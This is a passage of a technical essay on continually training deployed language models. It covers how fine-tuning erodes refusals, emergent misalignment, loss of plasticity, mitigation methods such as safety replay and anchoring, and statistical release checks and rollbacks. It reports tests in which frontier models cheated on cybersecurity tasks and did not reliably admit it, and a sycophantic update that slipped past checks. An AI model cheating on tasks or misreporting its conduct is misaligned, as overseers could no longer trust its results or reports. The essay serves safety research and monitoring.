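At the batch size Guo and colleagues used, five passes through 100 examples take only 25 updates. They stress that other abilities suffered much less, but the standard Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. These were large updates, and a team running a live product would probably notice such a drop. When Guo and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, compliance was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000, so gentler updates delayed the damage but did not prevent it.

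The damage was easy to reverse. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples brought compliance back to zero. The team also copied the final layer's internal state from a safe model into its damaged version while both processed the same harmful request. This restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusing. The damaged model evidently still detected harmful requests, but its last layers no longer produced a refusal in response. If the model had crossed a high barrier into another basin, ten examples would probably not have brought it back.

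*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why such failures look sudden. It assumes that safety depends strongly on a few directions in parameter space, and that training on an unrelated task initially moves the model in other directions. The curvature of the new task's loss then bends the path towards the sensitive directions. Movement along them grows as t², where t is the step size times the number of updates, and the harm grows as the square of that movement, or t⁴.

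Halfway through such a decline, the harm is only a sixteenth of its final size, so a developer who checked then might see almost nothing wrong. A smaller step size delays the harm but does not change the shape of the curve. The fourth-power law applies only early in training and gives a minimum for the harm when its assumptions hold. The team's experiments support the idea that safety depends on a few directions, but they do not test the fourth power.

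In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three models on four harmless tasks in sequence: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. This is closer to a live loop, which trains on one batch of new material after another. Averaged over the four stages, compliance with harmful requests was 37% for Qwen2.5-7B (up from 2% at the start), 44% for Llama-3.1-8B (up from 3%) and 17% for Qwen3-4B.

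The standard deviations were 14, 23 and 8 percentage points, which Bach and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the stages. An anchor hardly helped, with averages of 34%, 44% and 18%, possibly because a penalty measured on ordinary tasks does little to constrain answers to harmful requests.

All these experiments trained models on fixed answers that came from other sources. A loop like Cursor's trains a model on its own output, which may be safer, as Fraser and colleagues' results with Llama suggest. The models in these experiments were also small by the standards of late 2026, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models are as fragile.

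### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. The models, most clearly GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then also behaved badly on general prompts. The effect did not appear when the code was secure or when the prompts presented the insecure code as educational.

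Users who unknowingly accept insecure suggestions could push a code assistant in the same direction. But Betley and colleagues trained models on a dataset of insecure code, while a live feedback loop would mix a few such examples with much more ordinary work, and their experiment does not show how many would be enough to cause the change.

The change can also be abrupt. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner and colleagues found that models learned the internal directions behind this misbehaviour within a narrow range of training steps. However, Rao, Gong and colleagues later misaligned and realigned models repeatedly in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). They reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data and that sudden changes inside the model did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

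Rao and colleagues also found that apparently rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Refusals are usually short, so response length might also partly explain the quick recovery that Guo and colleagues observed, although their experiment with internal states is separate evidence that the ability to refuse survived.

It is also unclear whether emergent misalignment involves separate basins in the loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning-rate schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. This suggests that developers cannot rely on changing the schedule to avoid the problem, though a better solution may still exist.

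### When the model stops learning

The tracking formulas assume that a model with a constant step size keeps the same plasticity, or ability to learn from new data. Dohare and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained neural networks on long sequences of tasks and found that the networks gradually became worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than shallow networks.

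Language models also lose plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports tests on models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. After long training on a series of languages, the models became worse at learning Vietnamese, which was held out for testing. Larger models kept their plasticity for longer, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. Plasticity also declined when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

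The tests show that a model's ability to adapt can change even when the step size is constant. They did not include models with billions of parameters, though, and a deployed model may receive far less additional training than the tested models did.

The simple model can represent this loss as a falling restoring rate μ. In the earlier steady-drift illustration, the best step size gave a squared error of 1.2. If only μ changes, and it halves, both the noise and the lag grow, and the squared error rises to 3.2. Choosing a new step size reduces it only to 3.0, so the developer would have to restore the model's ability to learn in some other way.

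### What survives in large networks

The loss landscape of a large network is not a single bowl, but some conclusions hold anyway. Azizian and colleagues' results cover landscapes with many basins, where a model with a constant step size also keeps moving, so there is still a noise floor. Within a basin, the direction of the trade-off between noise and lag is also the same. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues support the link between step size and noise in language models.

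The exact constants are no longer valid, because they were derived for a loss with a fixed shape. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive the probability of a correct refusal is to one set of parameters in the final layer. After training on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity was 11.2 times as high as before, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. A developer who relied on an estimate made before an update could therefore badly underestimate how sensitive refusals are afterwards.

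The bell curve is the least reliable part of the simple model. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of responses at 99% of its checkpoints and in 60% at the remaining 1%. Its average rate is then 0.7%, and the bad checkpoints cause about six-sevenths of the misbehaviour. A developer who fitted a bell curve to a few months of normal checkpoints would estimate an average close to 0.1% and consider a rate of 60% practically impossible.

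## Lowering the residual while the model keeps adapting

A developer who wants less residual misbehaviour without freezing the model has to reduce noise, lag or feedback bias. Most methods reduce one of these errors but increase another.

### Lowering the step size and raising it again

The constant step size that works best in the long run is slow to cover a large initial distance. Cutler and colleagues therefore start with a step of 1/(2L), the largest their theory allows, and lower it in stages towards the best constant value. Each later stage uses a step halfway between the previous step and the best constant one, and lasts about 5/(ημ) updates. This is five recovery times, which is long enough for the error to fall to its new level before the next cut.

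They prove that this schedule reaches the same long-run error as the constant step, up to a constant factor, but sooner. Let E be the long-run squared error and D the starting squared distance. The guaranteed times are roughly

constant step: (σ²/μ²E) × ln(D/E)

schedule: (L/μ) × ln(D/E) + σ²/μ²E

When noise is high, σ²/μ²E is the large number, and the schedule avoids multiplying it by the logarithm.

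In the steady-drift illustration (μ = 1, σ = 10, Δ = 0.01), if the model starts 100 units from its target, the best constant step takes over 400 updates to get close to its long-run squared error of 1.2. A step that falls as 1/n until it reaches the same size takes about 100 updates to get that close. The stages Cutler and colleagues prescribe would take nearly 1,000 updates in total, because they chose lengths that work for every loss within their assumptions. A developer would do better to reduce the step size as their schedule does, but without using the prescribed stage lengths.

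The schedule doesn't lower the noise floor. Once the model has settled, the schedule helps again only if the target jumps. At a step of 0.016, the model in the illustration takes about 190 updates to close 95% of a sudden gap, compared with about 30 at a step of 0.1. The larger step also raises the noise variance from 0.8 to about 5, so the developer has to reduce the step again afterwards. To automate the schedule, the developer needs one test for when the model has settled and another for when the target has moved.

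*Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant learning rate* (Chee and Toulis, 2017) proposes halving the step size each time a test finds that the model has stopped making progress and only fluctuates. However, *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion, 2020) shows that a classic test of this kind fails even when the loss is a parabola. The test multiplies successive gradients together, because they tend to point the same way while the model approaches its target and in opposite directions once it hovers around the target.

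This is probably because the average product is small compared with the variation between products. For one settled parameter, the average is about −ημσ²/2, but individual products vary by about σ². At ημ = 0.01, a developer would need 160,000 updates to distinguish the average from zero by two standard errors, although the model recovers from a disturbance in about 100. Pesme and colleagues propose a different test, which detected the change accurately in their experiments.

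Large jumps of the target are easier to spot than a steady drift, which has no single moment of change to detect. *Error Bounds and Applications for Stochastic Approximation with Non-Decaying Gain* (2020) simulates a target that stays still except for a jump of 500 units about once every 1,000 updates, and uses a statistical test on windows of 25 updates to look for the jumps.

The increase also has to last. *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset* (2024) describes a small network tracking a mean that switched abruptly. Tripling the step size only at the switch worked no better than leaving it unchanged. Resetting all the parameters did help, but doing that to a language model would erase everything it had learned.

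Another option is an algorithm that adjusts the step size continuously. In a one-dimensional tracking problem, *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) found that IDBD, which learns its own step size, closely followed the best value as the drift sped up and slowed down. RMSProp, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, changed the step size in the wrong direction. Faster drift causes larger errors and therefore larger gradients, so RMSProp shrinks the step when the model needs a larger one. Adam also divides by gradient size, so developers can't rely on it alone to handle changes in drift speed.

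### More feedback per update

If each update uses n times as much feedback, the gradient noise falls from σ² to σ²/n. The effect on lag depends on where the extra feedback comes from. If more users supply it, updates can come as often as before, and the noise floor falls by a factor of n with no extra lag. If the developer simply waits n times as long, the target moves n times as far between updates. The two errors become

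noise variance ≈ ησ²/(2nμ), lag = nΔ/(ημ)

A step size of η/n with the original batches would give exactly the same values, so waiting for a larger batch is equivalent to cutting the step size.

Cursor's team found that Composer needs large batches because its objective is noisy. But Jackson and colleagues note that waiting too long to collect a batch makes the data less on-policy, which makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Users currently respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, users will respond less often but to a finished result, which should make each response more informative.

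The best measurements of the effects of batch size come from training on mathematics problems. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, using 64 to 4,096 problems per update and eight answers per problem. They used Adam and raised the step size in proportion to the square root of the batch size. From 64 to 1,024 problems, runs given the same total number of answers learned about equally well. The average size of the gradient, a rough proxy for its noise, fell almost in proportion to the inverse square root of the batch size, as the theory predicts.

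Beyond that range, the benefit shrank. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 problems reduced the gradient's size to 82% of its previous value, rather than the predicted 71%. When Li and colleagues doubled a batch of 128 without changing the step size, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same accuracy, because the larger batch effectively reduced the step size per answer.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also found that training with larger batches is slower but reaches higher final performance, which is consistent with a lower noise floor. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) proposes using small batches while the policy changes quickly and larger ones as it stabilises, which has much the same effect as a decaying step size. Neither paper tested whether its results hold when the target changes during training.

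### Averaging checkpoints

A developer can also keep training at a fairly large step size but release a moving average of the parameters:

released = (1 − w) × previously released + w × latest

A small weight w averages over roughly the last 1/w updates. For one parameter and small steps,

noise variance ≈ (ησ²/2μ) × w/(w + ημ), lag ≈ Δ/(ημ) + Δ/w

Averaging reduces the noise and increases the lag. A plain loop with a smaller step η′, chosen so that 1/(η′μ) = 1/(ημ) + 1/w, would have the same noise and steady lag. So in this simple model, averaging cannot improve on a well-chosen step size.

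Averaging can compensate for a badly chosen step size. In the steady-drift illustration, a step of 0.05 is too large and gives a squared error of about 2.6. Averaging with w = 0.024 reduces the error to 1.2, the same as the best constant step achieves without averaging. But when the step is already the best one, averaging with w = 0.016 raises the error from 1.2 to about 2.0. Cutler and colleagues prove a bound on the excess loss for this kind of average with a weight of about ημ/2. The bound is of order ησ² + Δ²/(μη²), so the step size still has to balance noise against drift.

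Averaging is easier to tune than the step size because a developer can compute and compare several averages from one training run, whereas each new step size needs its own run. In a live loop, however, users react to the averaged model, so their feedback is not fully on-policy for the parameters being trained. Longer averages increase this mismatch. The checkpoints must also lie in the same loss basin, because averaging two good models from different basins may produce a bad one.

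Averaging gradients instead of parameters is a form of momentum. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that a smaller step with more momentum can give nearly the same expected result with less variation between runs. The theorem covers runs with a fixed number of updates, so it doesn't show that this lowers the noise floor when updates continue indefinitely.

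### Anchoring to a reference model

An anchor adds a second pull, towards a reference model. Let x be the parameter's distance from what feedback currently rewards, and let r be the reference's position on the same scale. With a penalty of ½λ(x − r)², the average gradient is μx + λ(x − r), which is zero at

x = r × λ/(μ + λ)

The total restoring rate is now μ + λ, so the variance falls to

V ≈ ησ²/(2(μ + λ))

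An anchor that removes a fifth of the variance therefore also pulls the model a fifth of the way back to the reference. For a KL anchor of strength β, λ is approximately β times the Fisher information, so the pull is strongest on the parameters that most affect the model's outputs.

Suppose μ = 1, σ² = 1, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. The anchor lowers the variance from 0.0050 to about 0.0045. If the reference is one unit from the target, the anchor also shifts the model by 0.09, which adds 0.008 to the squared error, or 18 times the reduction in variance. The anchor lowers the total error only while the reference is within about 0.23 of the target. A steadily drifting target eventually moves farther than that from any fixed reference, so an anchor that helps at first later increases the error.

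The calculation changes if users' feedback is biased, because the reference may then be closer than the users' target to what the developer wants. If the bias is b and the reference is exactly right, the anchor reduces the model's distance to the desired setting from b/μ to b/(μ + λ). Unlike a smaller step or a larger batch, an anchor can reduce the effect of feedback bias, but only if the developer has reason to trust the reference.

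*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) prevents staleness by making the reference a moving average of the model's parameters. If the reference moves a fraction κ of the way to the model after each update, both eventually settle at the same point, and the permanent pull disappears. The anchor still reduces noise as long as the reference moves more slowly than the model recovers from disturbances. Under steady drift, the anchor adds λΔ/(κμ) to the lag.

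On mathematics problems, this method outperformed GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whether the model had one attempt or several. A program can check the answers to these problems. If user feedback is biased, however, a moving reference would follow the model to the wrong point and give no lasting protection.

### Replaying safety data

A developer can avoid some of this conflict by anchoring only the behaviours whose rules seldom change. Replay does roughly this by mixing stored examples of safe behaviour into later training.

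Alssum and colleagues compared replay with other ways of preserving earlier skills. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests that sounded harmful. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary tasks, including 5,000 school mathematics problems and 10,000 programming tasks, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The methods that stored safety examples kept one for every 20 new training examples, so only 250 for mathematics.

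Dark experience replay (DER) stores each request with the safe model's scores for possible next tokens, and penalises the square of any change in those scores. A-GEM also stores examples, and if an update would increase the loss on them, it removes the part of the update responsible. Refresh Learning combines replay with a step that unlearns less important information. Learning without forgetting (LwF) stores no examples and instead keeps the model's internal state on the new data close to what it was before. MagMax trains as usual and merges the models afterwards.

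| Method | Compliance after mathematics | Mathematics score | Compliance after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

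Every method that used stored safety examples kept compliance below 1% on these two tasks and lowered task performance by less than three points.

The results varied more between methods when 10% of the mathematics data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. Compliance was 2.3% with DER and 2.7% with LwF, but 16.6% with A-GEM and 76.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. When the harmful share rose to 20%, compliance rose to 55.6% with LwF but only to 3.5% with DER. However, after training with 10% harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

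The theory suggests that DER works well because its penalty depends only on how far the model's scores have moved, whereas the pull from a low reward fades as misbehaviour becomes rare. If the penalty has strength λ and acts directly on the log-odds, it supplies a constant restoring rate, and the variance of the log-odds stays near ησ²/2λ however rare the behaviour is. The penalty also opposes any constant push from users or from training on other tasks.

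Models trained with replay still need a small step size. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) trained models on a series of datasets with step sizes that fell to a constant floor. A lower floor markedly reduced forgetting, and forgetting was much worse without replay.

The survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun et al., 2026) rates the storage needs of replay as high and mentions the privacy problem of keeping old examples. Both objections matter less for safety, where a few hundred examples written by the developer may be enough. A more serious problem is that stored answers go out of date. If the developer changes the rules about what to refuse, replay keeps training the model to follow the old ones.

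### Choosing which examples to learn from

Besides adding replay data, a developer can also leave out some training examples. Bach and colleagues found that examples with large gradients caused most of the damage to safety. These were often questions with very short expected answers, whereas the original model tended to write at length.

Their method first discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average, which leaves about 68%. It then keeps the remaining examples whose gradient sizes are closest to the median, up to a fifth of the original batch. They tested it on the sequence of four harmless tasks described in the previous section. The table shows average compliance with harmful requests.

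| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Part of the improvement comes from training on less data, as the random selection shows, but most of it depends on which examples remain. Task scores stayed about the same for Llama and rose by 1.8 and 3.9 points for the two Qwen models. Choosing the smallest gradients made the models even safer but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with the median rule. Capping the size of each update helped much less, leaving compliance at 31.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The selection required 51% more computation.

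The method could backfire in a loop that learns from users. When a user objects to a rare misbehaviour, that example has a large gradient because the model gave the response a low probability. A filter that keeps only typical gradients would discard the examples that correct rare misbehaviour. It would also discard the most surprising feedback after a sudden change in users' needs, which would increase the lag. Bach and colleagues trained on fixed answers, so they did not test either case.

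### A fast part and a slow part

Another approach is to let a small part of the system adapt quickly while the rest barely changes. The split gives no advantage if both parts receive the same gradient and their effects add up, because together they behave like one parameter whose step size is the sum of theirs. The split helps if the fast part can hold temporary information, so that the slow part needs to change only for lasting improvements and can have a lower noise floor.

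*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) used written instructions as the fast part. Every six training steps, a second language model studied the trained model's mistakes and proposed changes to a small set of prompts. Ordinary reinforcement learning then updated the parameters using the best of these prompts. Most experiments used the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

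On three tasks, the combination matched the best result of ordinary reinforcement learning in 1.4 to 3 times fewer steps. It also left the model closer to its starting point, with up to 70% less KL divergence at the same reward. On mathematics there was no such difference, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to a starting model that followed instructions poorly.

The researchers then changed the task every 200 steps, which is closer to training on an objective that keeps changing. After learning to verify facts, the model had to predict the output of computer programs. Ordinary reinforcement learning gained only 2.6 percentage points on this second task, while the combined method gained 21.3. This suggests that changing the parameters less preserved the model's ability to learn new tasks.

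The trained parameters depend on their prompt. On the program task, the combined method reached 43.1% with its prompt but only 25.1% without it, compared with 38.1% for ordinary training. A developer would therefore have to release and roll back the parameters and prompt together. The prompt search also increased the number of responses the model generated per training step by 18% to 48%.

These tasks mostly had checkable answers, and the experiments did not measure misbehaviour. A fast part trained on biased user feedback could learn the bias just as quickly. But prompts are easy to read, and a developer can replace them quickly when something goes wrong, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

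Parts of a model that update quickly can also forget quickly. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a network with a large memory that updates as it processes text, while its other parameters stay frozen. The network processed four million tokens from each of six kinds of text in turn. It adapted to each kind, but later texts often overwrote what it had stored from earlier ones. Making the adjustable part small doesn't guarantee safety either. Guo and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, which delayed the loss of safety but didn't prevent it.

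### Losses that allow for wrong labels

The noise-resistant losses and corrections described earlier undo the shift caused by random feedback errors only under strong assumptions. The losses that Nishimori and colleagues tested require every label to be equally likely to be flipped. The correction by El Mansouri and colleagues allows different error rates for good and bad responses, but it needs good estimates of both rates.

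How often users misjudge a response probably depends on what it contains. They notice a missing bracket more reliably than a security hole, so a single overall error rate is too high for some faults and too low for others.

A correction based on the wrong noise rate can make feedback bias worse. In the earlier example, users accept insecure suggestions 27% of the time and secure ones 25%. If the developer believes that 20% of reactions are random flips and divides every difference in reward by 1 − 2 × 0.2, or 0.6, the insecure version's undeserved advantage grows from 0.02 to 0.033. With the same anchor strength of 0.01, the share of insecure code at the optimum rises from about 7% to about 22%.

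Even when its assumptions hold, rescaling the rewards shortens the lag and raises the noise, just as a larger step size would.

### How each method affects the three errors

The entries describe long-run effects unless they state otherwise.

| Method | Noise | Lag | Feedback bias | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying the step size to a positive floor | Falls to the floor's level | Rises to the floor's level | No change | Needs estimates of noise and drift |
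| Raising the step size after a change | Rises temporarily | Falls temporarily | No change | False alarms; may leave a good basin |
| Larger batches from more users | Falls | No change | No change | Needs more feedback |
| Larger batches from waiting longer | Falls | Rises | No change | Later corrections |
| Averaging checkpoints | Falls | Rises | No change | Feedback is less on-policy |
| Fixed anchor | Falls | Error grows as the reference ages | Falls if the reference is good | Needs renewal |
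| Moving anchor | Falls | Rises | No lasting change | Follows biased feedback |
| Replaying safety data | Falls for the behaviours covered | Rises if the rules change | Falls for the behaviours covered | Needless refusals |
| Selecting examples by gradient size | Probably falls | Probably rises | May add a new bias | 51% more computing; may discard rare corrections |
| Fast and slow parts | Falls in the slow part | Falls where the fast part can adapt | No change | Overwriting; more computing |
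| Correcting for wrong labels | Rises | Falls | Removes only the shift from random errors | Can enlarge other biases |

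## Release checks and how much misbehaviour to tolerate

None of these methods brings residual misbehaviour to zero, so a developer also has to decide which checkpoints to release. The parameters keep fluctuating, so a checkpoint's misbehaviour rate depends on where they happen to be when the developer saves it. Testing can filter out some bad checkpoints, but it relies on a limited sample of responses.

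### What a test can filter

If a checkpoint breaks a rule with probability p, the chance that n independent responses are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 responses. A developer who sees 3,000 clean responses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 clean responses, and the number needed keeps growing in proportion as the limit is lowered.

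A test that allows no breaches would block most checkpoints whose true rate is only slightly below the limit, so a practical test has to allow a few. Distinguishing a breach rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1% takes about 8,000 responses if the developer accepts a 5% chance of blocking the better checkpoint and wants an 80% chance of blocking the worse one. For example, a rule that blocks any checkpoint with 13 or more breaches in 8,000 responses would block 6% of checkpoints whose true rate is 0.1% and pass 19% of those at 0.2%. If the developer has to estimate the acceptable rate from an earlier version, they need about 18,500 responses from each version.

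This rule gives little protection against ordinary fluctuation between checkpoints. Suppose the log-odds of misbehaviour have a variance of 0.1 across checkpoints, as in the earlier random-walk illustration, and the central rate is 0.1%. True rates then typically differ from the centre by about a third, and each test result has a random error of the same size. The rule would block about 15% of checkpoints, but the average rate would fall only from 0.105% for all checkpoints to 0.098% for those that pass.

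Sudden failures are far easier to catch. In the earlier example where 1% of checkpoints misbehaved 60% of the time, checking ten responses from each checkpoint would expose nearly every bad one, and blocking those checkpoints would cut the average misbehaviour rate from 0.7% to 0.1%.

Gradual deterioration can pass every test if the developer compares each checkpoint only with the previous one. A misbehaviour rate that rises by 2% of its value per release doubles in 35 releases, or about three days at 12 releases a day. If the rate starts at 0.1%, detecting one such rise would take about 31 million responses from each version. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version solves this problem, because the small changes add up to a detectable difference.

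A test also covers only the rules that someone thought to include, which is how the sycophantic GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's checks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will reveal a type of failure that testers haven't seen. The classic Good-Turing estimate is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. If five types have each appeared once in 8,000 sessions, the estimated chance that the next session will reveal a new type is about 0.06%.

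Li and colleagues' method tests whether new failure types are rarer than some rate u by keeping a score that rises after each session with no new failure type and falls after each session with one. A high enough score justifies u as an upper bound. Developers can check the bound after every session and stop when it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee. On real records of coding agents, the bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound that is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. But the guarantee applies to a system that stays the same during testing, so developers cannot assume that a checkpoint's bound still holds after an update.

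### Misbehaviour rates of released models

On some tests, released models misbehave far more often than 0.1% of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests and counted a run as cheating if the model took a shortcut that the rules banned or that lay outside the task. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. With 475 runs per model, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the differences between the three GPT models could be due to chance.

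These rates show how a developer could monitor a model with fewer test runs. Detecting a rise from 9.1% to 18.2% takes about 80 runs, compared with 8,000 for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. The rates do not apply to everyday use, and they don't measure the effect of continual updating. Such a test helps only if its rate rises and falls with the rate in ordinary use, which the developer would have to verify.

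Asking the model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

### Several releases a day

At 12 candidates a day, a rule with a 6% false-alarm rate blocks at least one acceptable checkpoint on 55% of days. If the developer tests 20 separate rules this way, 73% of acceptable checkpoints fail at least one. Raising the threshold from 13 breaches to 17 reduces false alarms for a single rule to about one every three weeks, but 57% of checkpoints with a 0.2% breach rate then pass.

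False alarms also disrupt training. While a candidate is blocked, feedback still comes from users of the previous version. The developer must either discard the blocked update or continue training from it on this off-policy feedback.

The chance of missing a failure also grows with each bad version tested. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the probability that at least one of G bad versions passes as 1 − (1 − η)ᴳ, if each passes independently with probability η (here a pass rate, not the step size). At a pass rate of 19%, that is 57% after four bad versions and 92% after 12. However, successive checkpoints of a slowly changing model are similar, so a bad one that passes will probably fail at the next test.

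Sun and colleagues limit the lifetime risk, the chance of ever approving a bad version, by making each test stricter than the last. The error probability they allow for the rth update is proportional to 1/r². These probabilities have a finite sum, so the lifetime risk stays below a chosen limit however many updates follow. For a lifetime risk of 5% and a limit of 0.1% on misbehaviour, the first checkpoint would need about 3,500 clean responses. After a year of 12 updates a day, each checkpoint would need about 20,000. The requirement grows slowly, with the logarithm of r.

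They tested the idea on AI systems that make statistical decisions, such as whether two drug products are equivalent. Another model proposed ten updates in a row, and the target was a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Without validation, the rate reached 9.8% in one application and 18.3% in the other. With validation, it stayed at or below 4.5%, and the systems kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given.

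The guarantee requires new test data for every update. Otherwise, developers gradually select versions that do well on the stored cases, and in the extreme, a version could pass by getting only those cases right. Sun and colleagues could simulate unlimited data with known answers, but a chatbot developer would need a steady supply of new prompts that resemble current use and a reliable judge to grade the responses.

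A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first, which provides realistic prompts. But *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) points out that usage keeps shifting during the comparison, and that the same shift may have corrupted the new version.

### What a rollback costs

A rollback restores an older checkpoint, which followed an older target. In the steady-drift illustration, the squared error is normally 1.2 and the recovery time is about five days. Going back one day raises the squared error only to about 1.4, but the restored version keeps about 83% of any chance displacement that prompted the rollback. Going back a month makes the chance displacement nearly independent of the current one, but the target has since moved 3.6 units, and the squared error rises to about 19. That shift is more than 20 times the 0.16 units that noise typically moves the parameter in a single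 update.

Once training resumes, the model takes about 16 days to close 95% of the gap. If biased feedback caused the problem, the model returns to the same wrong point in that time unless the developer corrects the reward. A long rollback is therefore most useful after a sudden failure, when the old version was clearly better and the cause is unlikely to recur.

### Choosing a tolerance

How much misbehaviour is acceptable depends on the alternative, which is usually a frozen model that the developer replaces from time to time. The frozen model avoids the noise of continual updating, but its lag grows until the next replacement. To compare them, the developer adds up the harm from noise, lag and bias in the loop and subtracts the benefit of adapting, which is the lag that the frozen model would have had. This gives

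highest tolerable rate = frozen model's rate + (benefit of adapting ÷ harm per breach)

For example, suppose that in the steady-drift illustration, each unit of squared error means users get one fewer useful suggestion per 1,000 responses. The loop then loses 1.2 useful suggestions per 1,000 responses to noise and lag. Suppose also that a frozen model breaks a rule in 0.1% of responses, and that in the loop, noise raises this rate by half, to 0.15%, and feedback bias raises it by a further third, to 0.2%. Finally, suppose that one breach does as much harm as losing 50 useful suggestions.

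A frozen model that starts exactly on target and serves for 90 days falls 10.8 units behind. Its average squared error over that time is 10.8²/3, or about 39, so adapting saves about 38 suggestions per 1,000 responses. That saving is worth 0.75 breaches per 1,000 responses. The highest tolerable rate is 0.175%, so the loop's rate of 0.2% is too high.

| Frozen model replaced every | Suggestions saved by adapting, per 1,000 responses | Highest tolerable rate for the loop |
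|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −1.0 | 0.098% |
| 30 days | 3.1 | 0.106% |
| 90 days | 38 | 0.175% |
| 180 days | 154 | 0.41% |

The loop is the better choice only if the developer would otherwise wait more than about 103 days between versions. With weekly replacement, the frozen model is better even before counting breaches. The comparison favours freezing by assuming that each replacement starts exactly on target and costs nothing to prepare. It also assumes that the frozen model's misbehaviour rate stays constant, but that rate rises too if old suggestions become unsafe, for instance because someone finds a security hole in a library they call.

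The kind of drift matters even more than the prices. If the target moves by the same amount per update but follows a random walk, a frozen model's average squared error over 90 days is only 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the best loop. Freezing therefore gives more useful suggestions as well as fewer breaches. The loop becomes more useful only when the frozen model stays in service for more than about 167 days.

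### Limits on the worst checkpoint

The calculation treats every breach as equally bad, so it relies on the average rate, which isn't a sufficient guide for severe harms. Suppose two loops each handle 400 million responses a day with 12 checkpoints a day. One misbehaves 0.1% of the time at every checkpoint. The other misbehaves 0.05% of the time at 99% of its checkpoints and 5% of the time at the rest. Their averages are almost equal, but a bad checkpoint in the second loop causes about 1.7 million breaches in two hours, compared with 33,000 for a checkpoint in the first.

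If each breach is a minor annoyance, the difference hardly matters. If each one inserts the same security hole into somebody's program, attackers could exploit the programs faster than their owners can repair them. No number of useful suggestions can offset other harms, such as a death. The developer should limit the probability of ever releasing a checkpoint that causes such harms above a stated rate, as Sun and colleagues do for false positives.

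Frequent releases make it difficult to keep misbehaviour within a set limit. If one candidate in 1,000 exceeds the limit and no check blocks it, the chance of releasing at least one such candidate within a year is about 99%. A test that catches 95% of these candidates still leaves a chance of about 20%. If the limit is one breach per million responses, showing that a checkpoint meets it takes about three million responses without a breach. Testing random samples is then impractical, so the developer has to rely on prompts chosen to provoke the harm, filters that user feedback cannot change, or less frequent updates.

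### Should a deployed model ever stop learning?

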